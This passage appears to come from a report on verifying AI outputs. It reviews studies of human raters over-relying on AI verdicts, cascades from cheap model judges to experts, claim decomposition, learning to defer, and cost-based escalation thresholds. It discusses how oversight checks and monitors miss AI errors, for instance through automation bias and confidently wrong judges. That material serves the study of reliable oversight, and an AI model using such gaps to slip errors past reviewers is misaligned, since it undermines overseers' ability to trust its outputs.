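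The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so replacing it with these raters would have made the results worse.

But the AI had low confidence, 62% or less, in 280 of its verdicts. It was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the majority vote for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates this result slightly, although a range of cut-offs below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

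The AI made about 236 mistakes in all, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences the raters saw. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so, so no person checked them. Overall accuracy therefore could not have risen above 93.5%, even if the raters had been right every time.

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. New sessions were divided among ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

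| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row and the AI's own accuracy. Raters who saw the quotations without the AI's conclusions were more accurate where the AI was right and no less accurate where it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdicts gave a larger gain where the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points where it was wrong. Showing the overall verdict with only a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate where the AI was wrong. With the verdict alone, the drop was not statistically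 significant.

One group saw two complete arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but it did not help them when it was right, and their overall accuracy, 64.9%, was the lowest of all. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, so many may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

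The researchers then repeated the quotations-only condition with more raters to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority vote was right about 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. That is two percentage points higher than with unaided raters, but the two results aren't strictly comparable, because the unaided ratings came from the first experiment and many of the raters had practised by the time of this one.

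A later round, with about 471 raters in each condition, suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individual raters working without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. The table shows the combined accuracy of the AI and the raters' majority vote in this round.

| What raters saw for the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 90.5% |
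| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The quotations now added only 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant. Seeing the full output significantly lowered individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Dividing the work by confidence still improved on the AI alone, but nearly all of the benefit from assistance had disappeared. Jain and colleagues therefore call the complementarity of people and AI a moving target.

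The raters were crowd workers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, which limits what we can conclude about experts from the study. Help that novices stop needing after a few hours of practice may be even less useful to specialists. But specialists may also be better than the AI on many more questions, which would make escalation more valuable. Checking a sentence with a web search is also very different from checking a research proof, for which the decisive evidence may not exist online. The general finding most likely to carry over is that the best help for a reviewer depends on the reviewer's skill and on which cases they receive.

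### Remedies

Warnings and money did little to reduce over-reliance on the AI in the DeepMind study. Raters saw repeated notices that the AI's output could be misleading. In a separate experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, so they were probably trying harder. But the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

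Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring an initial decision before people see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. The reviewer has to search the whole proof or image before learning which parts the AI focused on, which also addresses the reduced searching in the eye-tracking study. The system also records two answers from each reviewer, so its operators can count how often reviewers switched from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after seeing the AI's verdict. However, reviewers must read every case in full on their own, and they may defend their first answer against good advice.

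A stricter version never shows raters the verdict. In the last round of the DeepMind study, raters were 90.3% accurate under this version, compared with 88.9% when they saw everything. Hiding the verdict is therefore a sensible default for practised reviewers handling cases on which the AI is unreliable.

**Showing evidence without a verdict** has the most direct support, but that support comes from relatively unpractised raters. It also takes time. Every form of help in the DeepMind study made raters slower, and the forms with quotations were among the slowest. For a proof, the AI might open each cited paper at the relevant theorem, or list the steps that use an outside result, without saying whether they are valid. The choice of evidence can still steer a reviewer, because it won't point to a gap that the AI has overlooked.

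A working system can measure automation bias by planting errors, as all the experiments with deliberately wrong advice do. Someone inserts claims known to be wrong, each with a confident "accept" from the judge attached, and counts how many the reviewer catches. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. Catching 15 of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Planted errors might also counteract the low-prevalence effect. Adding 60 flawed proofs to the 660 confident acceptances would raise the share of flawed ones from 1.5% to almost 10%, and the simple referee in the model above would then miss far fewer of the real flaws. This benefit is a prediction from a model, and none of the trials described here tested it. Adding the proofs would also require 60 extra readings and cause some additional false rejections.

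The planted errors have to resemble real ones. First Proof's referees found gaps at the hardest steps and citations to papers that did not contain the cited result, so a reviewer who catches planted sign errors may still miss the errors AI systems make. Introducing a judge with a run of easy, correct verdicts is also unwise, because Dratsch and colleagues used such a run to build trust deliberately.

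**Adding a second reader.** A majority vote consistently improved on individual raters in the DeepMind study, by 5.5 points in the first experiment and by about 9 points on the difficult sentences in the repeat with quotations. Experts reading a paper also have reason to work in pairs because they notice different problems. Kim and colleagues found that only 3.1% of pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers overlapped, compared with 21.0% for two AI reviewers, so a second person adds more variety than a second model does.

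A vote's ability to correct errors depends on the readers being independent. If both see the same wrong verdict, it pushes them in the same direction, and the vote can't correct for it. The 88.9% accuracy of the DeepMind raters who saw the AI's full output was already the result of a majority vote. Two referees who never see the official verdict may still have consulted the same chatbot, since the survey of ICML reviewers suggests some would use one even under a ban.

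## Deciding which verifier gets a question

There are three main ways to assign verification questions: by the kind of claim, by the first verifier's confidence, or by sending every claim to the same combination of verifiers.

### Assigning questions by kind of claim

| Claim | Formal checker | Model judge | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theorem | Settles it, because fixed rules cover every step | Adds little, because it can misread what a kernel checks exactly | Adds little, because nobody can read millions of lines |
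| Statement fidelity | Helps a little: a proof of the negation exposes some bad statements | Good first reader: compares two texts in minutes but can miss a changed condition | Decides, because the question is what the original words mean |
| Written proof step | Helps only after translation, which may depart from the text | Good first reader, but weak on assumptions that a field leaves unstated | Decides doubtful steps, if the expert is a specialist |
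| Program property | Settles it for a written specification, and covers nothing outside it | Finds likely bugs but can't rule out others | Decides what the program is supposed to do |
| Sourced fact | Confirms that a quotation or figure appears in the source | Good with the source open, unreliable from memory | Decides whether to trust an unclear or doubtful source |
| Novelty | Finds only an identical theorem in a formal library | Searches widely, but an empty search proves little | Best available, because experts recognize old results in new notation |
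| Importance | No use, because there is no formal definition | Can only predict what people would say | Decides, though experts often disagree |
| Intent | No use, because the file does not record what the user wanted | Can point out likely mismatches | Only the person who asked can decide |

A formal checker has the last word in only two of the eight rows, and in both of them somebody must first write down the right statement. It is still worth using wherever it applies, even if a model judge would find nearly all the same errors. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this on argument graphs, which are diagrams of the statements in a text and of which ones support or attack which others. They propose checking an AI-generated graph in a fixed order:

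1. A program looks for missing fields, duplicate labels, broken links and circular support, and confirms that each statement appears in the source text.
2. A solver works out which claims survive the attacks on them, and flags the graph if its main claim does not.
3. A model judge decides whether the graph matches the text.
4. If the system is unsure, several models debate the question.
5. A person decides whatever is left.

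Their experiment compared the program with a model judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on graphs of 112 short texts that people had annotated. The researchers planted one structural defect at a time, which gave 404 defective graphs. The judge caught between 96% and 100% of each type of defect, but it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6% of them changed between identical requests. It took almost three seconds per graph, compared with about a millisecond for the program. The program made no errors, but only because the researchers had used it to define the defects. They have not yet built the solver level or tested the whole sequence.

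They also found a kind of error that neither verifier could catch. Each argument in a graph has a "scheme", such as argument from expert opinion. Schemes were supposed to come from a standard list, but the format accepted any text, so the program had no list to check against and the judge had no criterion to apply. Of 112 new graphs generated by a model, 24 contained schemes that do not exist. So sorting claims by kind works only if someone has assigned every kind to a verifier.

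A formal checker can gain a lot by refusing questions that do not suit it, as work on financial claims shows. In *VeriFin* (2026), a language model reads a question about a company and the evidence retrieved for it, then chooses the figures, units, reporting periods and formula for the check. The claimed answer does not influence the facts or constraints used to check it. A solver then does the arithmetic with data from the company's filings. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a curated list, and the system abstains if the formula's origin is unclear. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

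### What a pass guarantees

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts verifiers by where their standard of correctness comes from, using a six-level scale called Verification Autonomy Levels.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem's text or code | The output matches those rules |
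| L2 | Known answers, measurements or another independent source of truth | The answer given is correct |
| L3 | One property, written in a system that can decide it | Nothing relevant to that property is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | A method that works for any property whatever | No such method can exist |

The most useful distinction is between L2 and L3. Suppose an AI is asked to solve x² = 4x and answers x = 4. Substituting 4 into the equation confirms the answer (L2) but doesn't reveal that x = 0 is missing. A symbolic solver that finds every root does (L3). Yin argues that claims about the open world can't be verified beyond L2. For example, a fact-checker can confirm every side effect on a list but can't prove that the list is complete.

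The levels describe guarantees, not accuracy. Yin puts a second model's verdict at L0 because its mistakes may resemble those of the model it is checking. Yet the graders in the Ramanujan Challenge were right 82% of the time about whether a written proof was correct, which is useful evidence even without a guarantee. A verifier at a high level can also depend on a less reliable step. A Lean kernel is at L4, but if a language model wrote the formal statement, the statement is at L0. In one of Yin's tests, a checker was right on all 42 trial cases but failed in use because the model under test had split the problem up wrongly and given the checker the wrong pieces.

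### Breaking an output into claims

A person or program has to divide an AI output into separate claims before sending them to verifiers. Even a single step of reasoning may need two verifiers. *LogicTrack* (2026) separates each step into what is already established, any further assumptions, and a new conclusion. For example, a step might read, "The office closes on public holidays, and Monday is a public holiday, so the office is closed on Monday." A solver checks whether the conclusion follows, and a model judge decides whether there is good reason to believe that Monday is a public holiday.

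The solver has to check the right property, though. In *SymStep* (2026), a program keeps a grid of the possibilities in a logic puzzle and rejects any deduction that contradicts earlier deductions it has accepted. It doesn't check that the deduction follows from the clues. If nothing so far rules out that Anna owns the cat, the program may accept that claim even if a model invented it.

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) break whole solutions into steps without using a formal language. One model proposes a solution, and another rewrites it as a series of states. Each state lists what the solution has established so far and what remains to be found. Every step from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The judges are all language models, and the type of justification determines which one checks the step. One judge redoes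 computations, one looks up citations, and one compares supposed facts with the problem's text. A further judge checks the starting state.

The central rule is that the justification must cover everything that changed. If S is one state, S′ the next and e the justification, then

changes(S, S′) ⊆ changes that e permits.

For example, suppose a step goes from ab = ac to b = c with the justification "divide by a", which works only if a is not zero. If the previous state does not include a ≠ 0, the computation judge should reject the step. The same assumption is easy to miss in ordinary prose. If any judge objects, another model decides whether all the objections are pedantic. If any is not, the system tries to repair the solution and declines to certify it if the repair fails.

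Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that this format would help with hidden premises and invented citations, because it exposes them, but not with wrong arithmetic or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in prose. To test this, they had GPT-5.5 with web search judge 95 machine-written proofs both in prose and in this format. Each proof had one planted error.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by reading the whole proof |
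|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| All | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Nearly all the gain came from hidden premises, as predicted. However, the test included 15 sound proofs, and the paper does not report how many of them each method rejected, so the step-by-step judges may also have been stricter in general.

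The advantage disappeared on errors that nobody had planted, perhaps because few of them were hidden premises. The system attempted 185 expert-level questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. Claude Opus and a GPT-5.5 agent each read the same answers whole and gave a confidence score. Of the 105 answers that Claude Opus scored highest, 97 were correct, compared with 98 of the GPT-5.5 agent's top 105. The system also declined 80 questions, 58 of which the original solver had answered correctly.

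A method like this can cover more of an output in some subjects than in others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where a multi-step synthesis is hard to express as citations and computations.

### Errors between the pieces

Some errors are not in any single piece. Saldivar and Slivinski give two examples that can get past all of their judges. The starting state may misstate the problem, for instance by replacing "at most" with "at least", even though every step after it is valid. A term may also change meaning between steps. Step 3 of a proof might use "bounded" to mean that one limit holds for all n, while step 9 uses it to mean that each n has its own limit. Each step is valid under its own reading, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

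True statements can add up to a false impression. A reader who is told that "patients took the drug" and "90% of them recovered within a week" will infer that the drug works, even if 90% of untreated patients also recover within a week. *SoK* treats this as a limit on formal methods, because they check what a text states, not what readers infer from it. The survey also found no criterion that guarantees splitting a claim into parts preserves its truth.

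Different splitting methods also produce different pieces. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 33 across methods. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) split two sentences by hand and found that the automatic methods missed many of the claims, so no verifier could have checked them.

The number of pieces matters because the usual rule accepts a text only if every piece passes. If a verifier wrongly rejects a share r of true pieces, and its errors are independent, a fully correct text with n pieces passes with probability

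(1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 5%, a correct biography passes 36% of the time if the splitter produces 20 claims, and 18% of the time if it produces 33. In practice, errors on related claims probably occur together, so splitting lowers the pass rate less than these figures suggest.

Experiments on fact-checking give little reason to split short claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that judging the pieces of a claim separately cost two to four times as much and barely changed GPT-4's accuracy. Training a model to split claims may help, but *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) still reached only 71% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That paper used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, so a newer judge might do better with the same pieces.

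One remedy is to check individual steps and then review the whole solution. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that does both. One model checks pivotal steps and is given only the step and the results it depends on, so the rest of the solution can't bias its verdict. Another model reviews the complete solution. If a human has time for only one of these jobs, the full review is probably the better choice, because programs and model judges already do fairly well on isolated steps.

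### Why escalation should raise accuracy

Sorting by kind treats all questions of one kind alike, although some proof steps are much harder to judge than others. Escalation by confidence tries to separate the hard from the easy. The case for it has three premises:

1. The cheap verifier is wrong more often when its confidence is low.
2. On those low-confidence questions, the next verifier is right more often than the cheap one.
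3. The next verifier judges them as well as it would have done without the cheap one.

If all three hold, replacing the low-confidence verdicts makes the system more accurate. The gain over using the cheap verifier alone is

e × (A₂ − A₁),

where e is the share of questions escalated, and A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and the next verifier on those questions. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, for example, e was 14.6% and the raters were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the escalated sentences, which gives a gain of 1.6 points.

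Premise 1 does not appear in the formula. If the next verifier is better on average, even escalating questions at random will raise accuracy. Low confidence is useful because it picks out the questions on which A₁ is low, so each escalation brings more benefit. Premise 2 can fail even though the next verifier is usually better overall, because that verifier must be better on the questions it actually gets, which are often hard for everyone. Premise 3 can fail if a reviewer sees the earlier verdict and follows it.

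### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what the best possible rule would be. Let p₁(x) be the probability that the cheap verifier is right about question x, p₂(x) the same for the next one, and c the cost of escalating. The best rule escalates when

p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c.

A confidence threshold uses only p₁. It does as well as the best rule if sorting questions by p₁ gives the same order as sorting them by p₁ − p₂. This happens, for example, when the next verifier is equally accurate on every question, because subtracting a constant p₂ doesn't change the order. If p₂ varies between questions, the two orders can differ.

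| Question | Judge right | Expert right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this step follow? | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Does the cited article contain this theorem? | 75% | 97% | 22 points |
| Will people still use this result in ten years? | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

A perfectly calibrated judge is least confident about the last question, so a confidence threshold sends that question to the expert first, even though the expert is no better than the judge at answering it. The expert would help most with the citation.

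Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence alone does badly, and demonstrated each with image classifiers:

- **The next verifier is a specialist.** They paired a general classifier with one trained mostly on pictures of dogs. The confidence rule sent it difficult pictures of other things, on which it was worse than the general one.
- **The labels are noisy.** They gave random labels to all the training images in some categories. Both classifiers then did equally badly on those categories, but the confidence rule kept escalating them.
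- **The questions have changed.** They trained both classifiers on data in which some categories were rare, then tested them on an even mix. Confidence learned on the old mix was a poor guide to the new one.

All three have counterparts in verification. A number theorist is a specialist, questions about future importance may have no reliable answer, and a model judge tuned on textbook exercises may later receive research proofs.

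Using the next verifier's confidence to route questions would require running that verifier on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network on labelled examples to predict, from the first classifier's output, when the second would be right and the first wrong. The network beat the confidence rule in all three situations. It made little difference with two good general classifiers and clean data, and in one test it overfit its training examples and did poorly on new ones. A plain threshold is therefore a reasonable default when the next verifier is strong on all kinds of questions.

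### A cheap judge in front of an expensive one

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with current models. JEV is a commercial typed decision model that returns probabilities and no text, and the study takes the highest probability as JEV's confidence. JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for the reasoning model GPT-6 Astra.

The kind of question also matters when choosing between two model judges. JEV scored within about two points of GPT-6 when the judge could reach a verdict just by reading the text, as in judging whether a document supports an answer. When the judge had to work something out, JEV trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

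Li and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What JEV judged | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|
| Pairs in which the better answer is also the more elaborate one | 0.87 |
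| Pairs in which both answers have the same style | 0.84 |
| Pairs in which the worse answer is the more elaborate one | 0.76 |
| Free prose, with no reference to compare it with | 0.50 |

An elaborate wrong answer can make JEV confidently wrong. When its confidence was between 90% and 95%, it erred on 26 of 151 pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 7 of 136 pairs in which both answers had the same style. On free prose, where the task was to spot invented content, it was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 91%. Premise 2 also failed there, because GPT-5.4, the strongest judge in that test, was right only 56% of the time. Escalating from JEV to GPT-5.4 would have cost more and barely improved accuracy.

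Escalation worked well where both premises held. The table shows a cascade that accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. Li and colleagues set the confidence thresholds in advance, using separate labelled pairs.

| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
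| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, new to the study (400 pairs) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new answers (170 pairs) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The cascade stayed within a point of GPT-6 or beat it every time, but it saved less as JEV got weaker. Using confidence to decide which judgments to escalate helped beyond the benefit of a better second judge. In a related analysis of 4,850 judgments, the cascade was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost.

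JEV's confidence was also nearly useless (AUROC 0.57) on pairs that tested explicit formatting instructions. A program can check many such instructions exactly, for example by counting words, so questions like these should go to a formal checker before anyone considers a judge's confidence.

A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether it makes a good first tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than JEV on both RewardBench and JudgeBench, but it had at least 90% confidence in over half of its errors. JEV had that much confidence in only 12% to 21% of its errors, so a cascade would escalate a much larger share of JEV's errors than of Gemini's. Li and colleagues did not test human review as a further tier, so these results support escalation between models more directly than escalation to experts.

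### Learning from the expert's record

Experts differ, and a rule can account for this by learning from their past decisions, an approach called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, assume a set of past cases that each include the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. If consulting the expert costs nothing extra, the best rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right. The expert may also know things that aren't in the machine's input, such as a patient's history, and the record shows how that knowledge affects the expert's answers without including the knowledge itself.

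Training the machine first and then comparing separate estimates of both chances can fail if the machine can learn only simple patterns, as Mozannar and Sontag show. Suppose most cases are of a type that the expert always gets right and the machine can't learn. A machine trained on its own will use its limited capacity on these common cases and may do badly on both types. It would do better to learn the rarer type and leave the common one to the expert.

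They therefore train both parts together by treating "defer" as one more answer the machine can give. For each past case, training raises the probability of the right answer. If the expert was right, it also raises the probability of "defer". The quantity to minimize is

−log P(right answer) − [expert was right] × log P(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. In cases the expert got wrong, only the first term remains, so the machine has a stronger reason to learn those.

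This is difficult to apply to research proofs because the only "right answer" on file is often the referee's own verdict. The referee then appears never to have made a mistake, so deferring every question to the referee looks like the best rule. The records need independent answers, such as later corrections, planted errors or verdicts from other referees. Many model judges also come from outside companies, so users can't retrain them and can only learn a rule for when to escalate, as Jitkrittum and colleagues did.

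*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) extends the idea to choosing what information the expert receives. Suppose referee A errs on 10% of citation questions unaided and 9% with the cited article, while referee B errs on 15% unaided and 4% with the article. If getting the article counts as two percentage points of error, A's best total is 10 (unaided) and B's is 6 (with the article). The question should go to B, with the article, although A is better unaided. This matches the finding that some forms of AI assistance improve a reviewer's accuracy and others reduce it.

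Learning such a rule takes even more data, because in principle every source has to be tried with every expert on every past case. Montreuil and colleagues show how to learn from records in which only some sources were tried. Their method also uses the errors each expert made unaided, which every record contains.

### The same verifiers for every question

A fixed combination of verifiers needs no confidence scores or training records, and it is the baseline any router has to beat. If a router uses fewer verifiers than a system that always uses all of them, that may be only because some of those verifiers were redundant.

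Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteAudit*, made this comparison on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For each problem they had one answer from a very small model and one from a larger model, Qwen3-4B. Three checks were available:

- The small model says whether its own answer is right.
- A program compares the two answers, and the larger model judges between them.
- The larger model says whether its own answer is right.

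A small network then picked one of the two answers based on the results of the checks that had been run. The four settings combined each of two small models with either the first two checks or all three. The score was accuracy minus a penalty for each check run, set so that running every check lowered the score by 10 percentage points.

In all four settings, always running only the comparison check gave the same accuracy as running every check, about 90%. Hu and colleagues then trained 480 routers of six types to choose which checks to run on each problem. None of the six types scored higher on average than the best fixed choice. In two settings, the most successful type learned to run the comparison check every time. Some older routers from the same project were 4 to 17 points less accurate than a fixed pair of checks, mainly because they relied on the small model's self-assessment too early.

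Routing could improve accuracy only slightly here. The larger model's answers were already right 89.3% of the time, and even the full set of checks added only about half a percentage point. The checks also tended to fail on the same problems. Hu and colleagues estimate that a router that knew in advance which checks would lead to the right answer would have scored only 1.1 to 1.7 points above the best fixed set of checks.

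The study also had little power to detect small gains. With 1,319 test problems and hundreds of comparisons, it would have detected a true gain of three points only 44% of the time, and one point only 3%. It used small models and one kind of problem, and none of its checks worked in a fundamentally different way, such as by running code. It therefore shows that routing among similar checks can be pointless, but it provides little evidence about routing between a Lean kernel, a model judge and a number theorist.

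Fixed combinations can also improve accuracy when their members make different mistakes. Saldivar and Slivinski combined their step-by-step system with the two judges that read whole answers. A majority vote accepted 102 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, while the best single method accepted 98 correct and 7 wrong. Requiring all three to agree raised the share of accepted answers that were correct to 97%, but only 67 of the 185 answers passed. However, every question needs all three verdicts, which is practical with models but rarely with experts.

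### Studies that report gains from routing

Tie, Luo and colleagues found that choosing a verifier for each question does help. In *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models*, they chose among 19 models as judges on six datasets, which included mathematics, code, writing and roleplay, and report much better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than with fixed judges. Some models were better at structured reasoning, while others suited subjective tasks or were more efficient. Hu and colleagues' checks lacked this kind of variety. But if the best judge depends mainly on the kind of task, such as mathematics or roleplay, a fixed judge for each kind might capture much of the gain without a trained router.

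The JEV cascade passes part of Hu and colleagues' test. Its accuracy compared well with GPT-6's, but GPT-5.6 Sol was a better fixed choice. On the 4,850 judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol alone was right 91.1% of the time at half of GPT-6's price, while the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 was right 90.2% of the time. A cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 reached 91.2% at about a third of the price of GPT-5.6 alone, so it was barely more accurate than the best single judge but much cheaper. The saving also depends on a good threshold, and this one was chosen using the same judgments that measured the result. With a looser threshold fixed in advance, the same pair of judges lost almost five points on JudgeBench.

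Hu and colleagues recommend measuring how much a perfect router could gain before training a real one. This requires only a set of questions with known answers and every verifier's verdict on each. For example, of the 350 pairs from JudgeBench, GPT-6 judged 326 correctly, and at least one of JEV and GPT-6 judged 335 correctly. Even a perfect choice between them would therefore add only 2.6 percentage points to GPT-6's accuracy, so the main reason to use JEV before GPT-6 is to save money.

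## Setting the threshold for escalation

Users can set a cascade's confidence threshold by comparing the expected cost of releasing a verdict with the expected cost of reviewing it. They can also choose the lowest threshold guaranteed to keep the error rate among released verdicts under a chosen limit. Either method helps only if confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which JEV's confidence failed to do on free prose.

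### Chow's rule and the cost of a review

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the rule in modern form. If a mistake carries a loss of 1 and a refusal carries a loss of c, the system should refuse whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less.

In a cascade, a refused question goes to an expert, who may also get it wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a version of the rule that allows for the expert's errors. Let p be the chance that the current verdict is right, E the cost of a released error, R the cost of a review, and h the expert's error rate on such questions.

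- Releasing the verdict costs (1 − p)E on average.
- Escalating it costs R + hE on average, which is the price of the review plus the cost of the expert's mistakes.

Escalating is cheaper when R + hE is less than (1 − p)E, which rearranges to

p < 1 − h − R/E.

Suppose a released error costs 1,000 and a review costs 50. The table shows the threshold for three experts and what each option costs for a verdict that is 85% likely to be right.

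| Expert's error rate (h) | Threshold | Cost of releasing the verdict | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 150 | 250 |

The same verdict should go to an expert who is wrong 5% of the time but not to one who is wrong 20% of the time. If h + R/E is 1 or more, escalation is never worthwhile, no matter how doubtful the verdict is.

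The relevant h is the expert's error rate on escalated questions, which are often harder than average. This rate can change as reviewers tire or gain practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule then compares the machine's reliability with the expert's current reliability, so the threshold has to change too.

### Imperfect experts

The threshold will be too high if it is calculated as though the expert never errs. With the costs above, that calculation gives 0.95. If the expert actually errs 5% of the time, a verdict with a 93% chance of being right would then go to review at an expected cost of 100, although releasing it would have an expected cost of 70.

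*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of overestimating a reviewer's accuracy in a simulation. A classifier used weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River was above 18°C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon. Missing a day above 18°C cost 100 units, a false alarm cost 3 and a review cost 1. When the simulated reviewer was right only 70% of the time, a policy that assumed a perfect reviewer escalated 44.0% of days and cost 1.99 units per day. A policy that used the reviewer's true accuracy escalated 36.8% of days and cost 1.56 units per day.

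Both policies were worse than having no reviewer. Making the classifier predict "warm" more readily, with no escalation, cost only 0.60 units per day. Changing the classifier's own cut-off might bring most of the benefit, so this is worth checking before paying for reviews.

An imperfect reviewer can also make the system less accurate. The classifier was already right on 93% of the escalated days, because misses were penalized so heavily that the policy escalated even slightly doubtful days. A reviewer with 90% accuracy therefore lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers were equally accurate on easy and hard days, which real reviewers probably aren't.

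### Separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections

The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. If the reviewer is perfect, the salmon policy should escalate a "cool" prediction when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%.

The same applies to a judge of proofs. Suppose releasing a flawed proof costs 1,000, discarding a sound one costs 200, a review costs 50, and the expert errs 5% of the time on both kinds of proof. If the judge accepts a proof with probability p of being right, the two options cost

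release: (1 − p) × 1,000

escalate: 50 + 0.05 × [p × 200 + (1 − p) × 1,000].

They are equal at p = 0.94 for an acceptance and p = 0.58 for a rejection. The judge's verdict should therefore go to the expert when p is below the threshold for that type of verdict.

These thresholds apply to the actual probability that a verdict is right, not to the confidence the judge reports. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes as a remedy.

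For example, the invented judge from the first section rejected 140 proofs with 95% confidence, and 30 of those rejections were wrong. If every error costs 1,000 and the threshold is 0.90, the judge's stated confidence is high enough to keep all 140 verdicts, and the 30 errors cost 30,000. But only 79% of the verdicts were right, which is below the threshold, so they should have gone to the expert. Expert review would have cost 7,000, and the expert's 5% error rate would have led to about 7 errors costing another 7,000, for a total of 14,000.

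Very high thresholds are especially hard to set. To apply the 1% limit on cool days, Yu and colleagues had to estimate tiny error probabilities from 1,195 past days, and the classifier had misclassified only about 8% of them. Their trained error model ranked risky days slightly better than plain confidence did, but with a perfect reviewer its loss was 0.57 units per day, compared with 0.42 for Chow's rule.

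### Costs in content moderation

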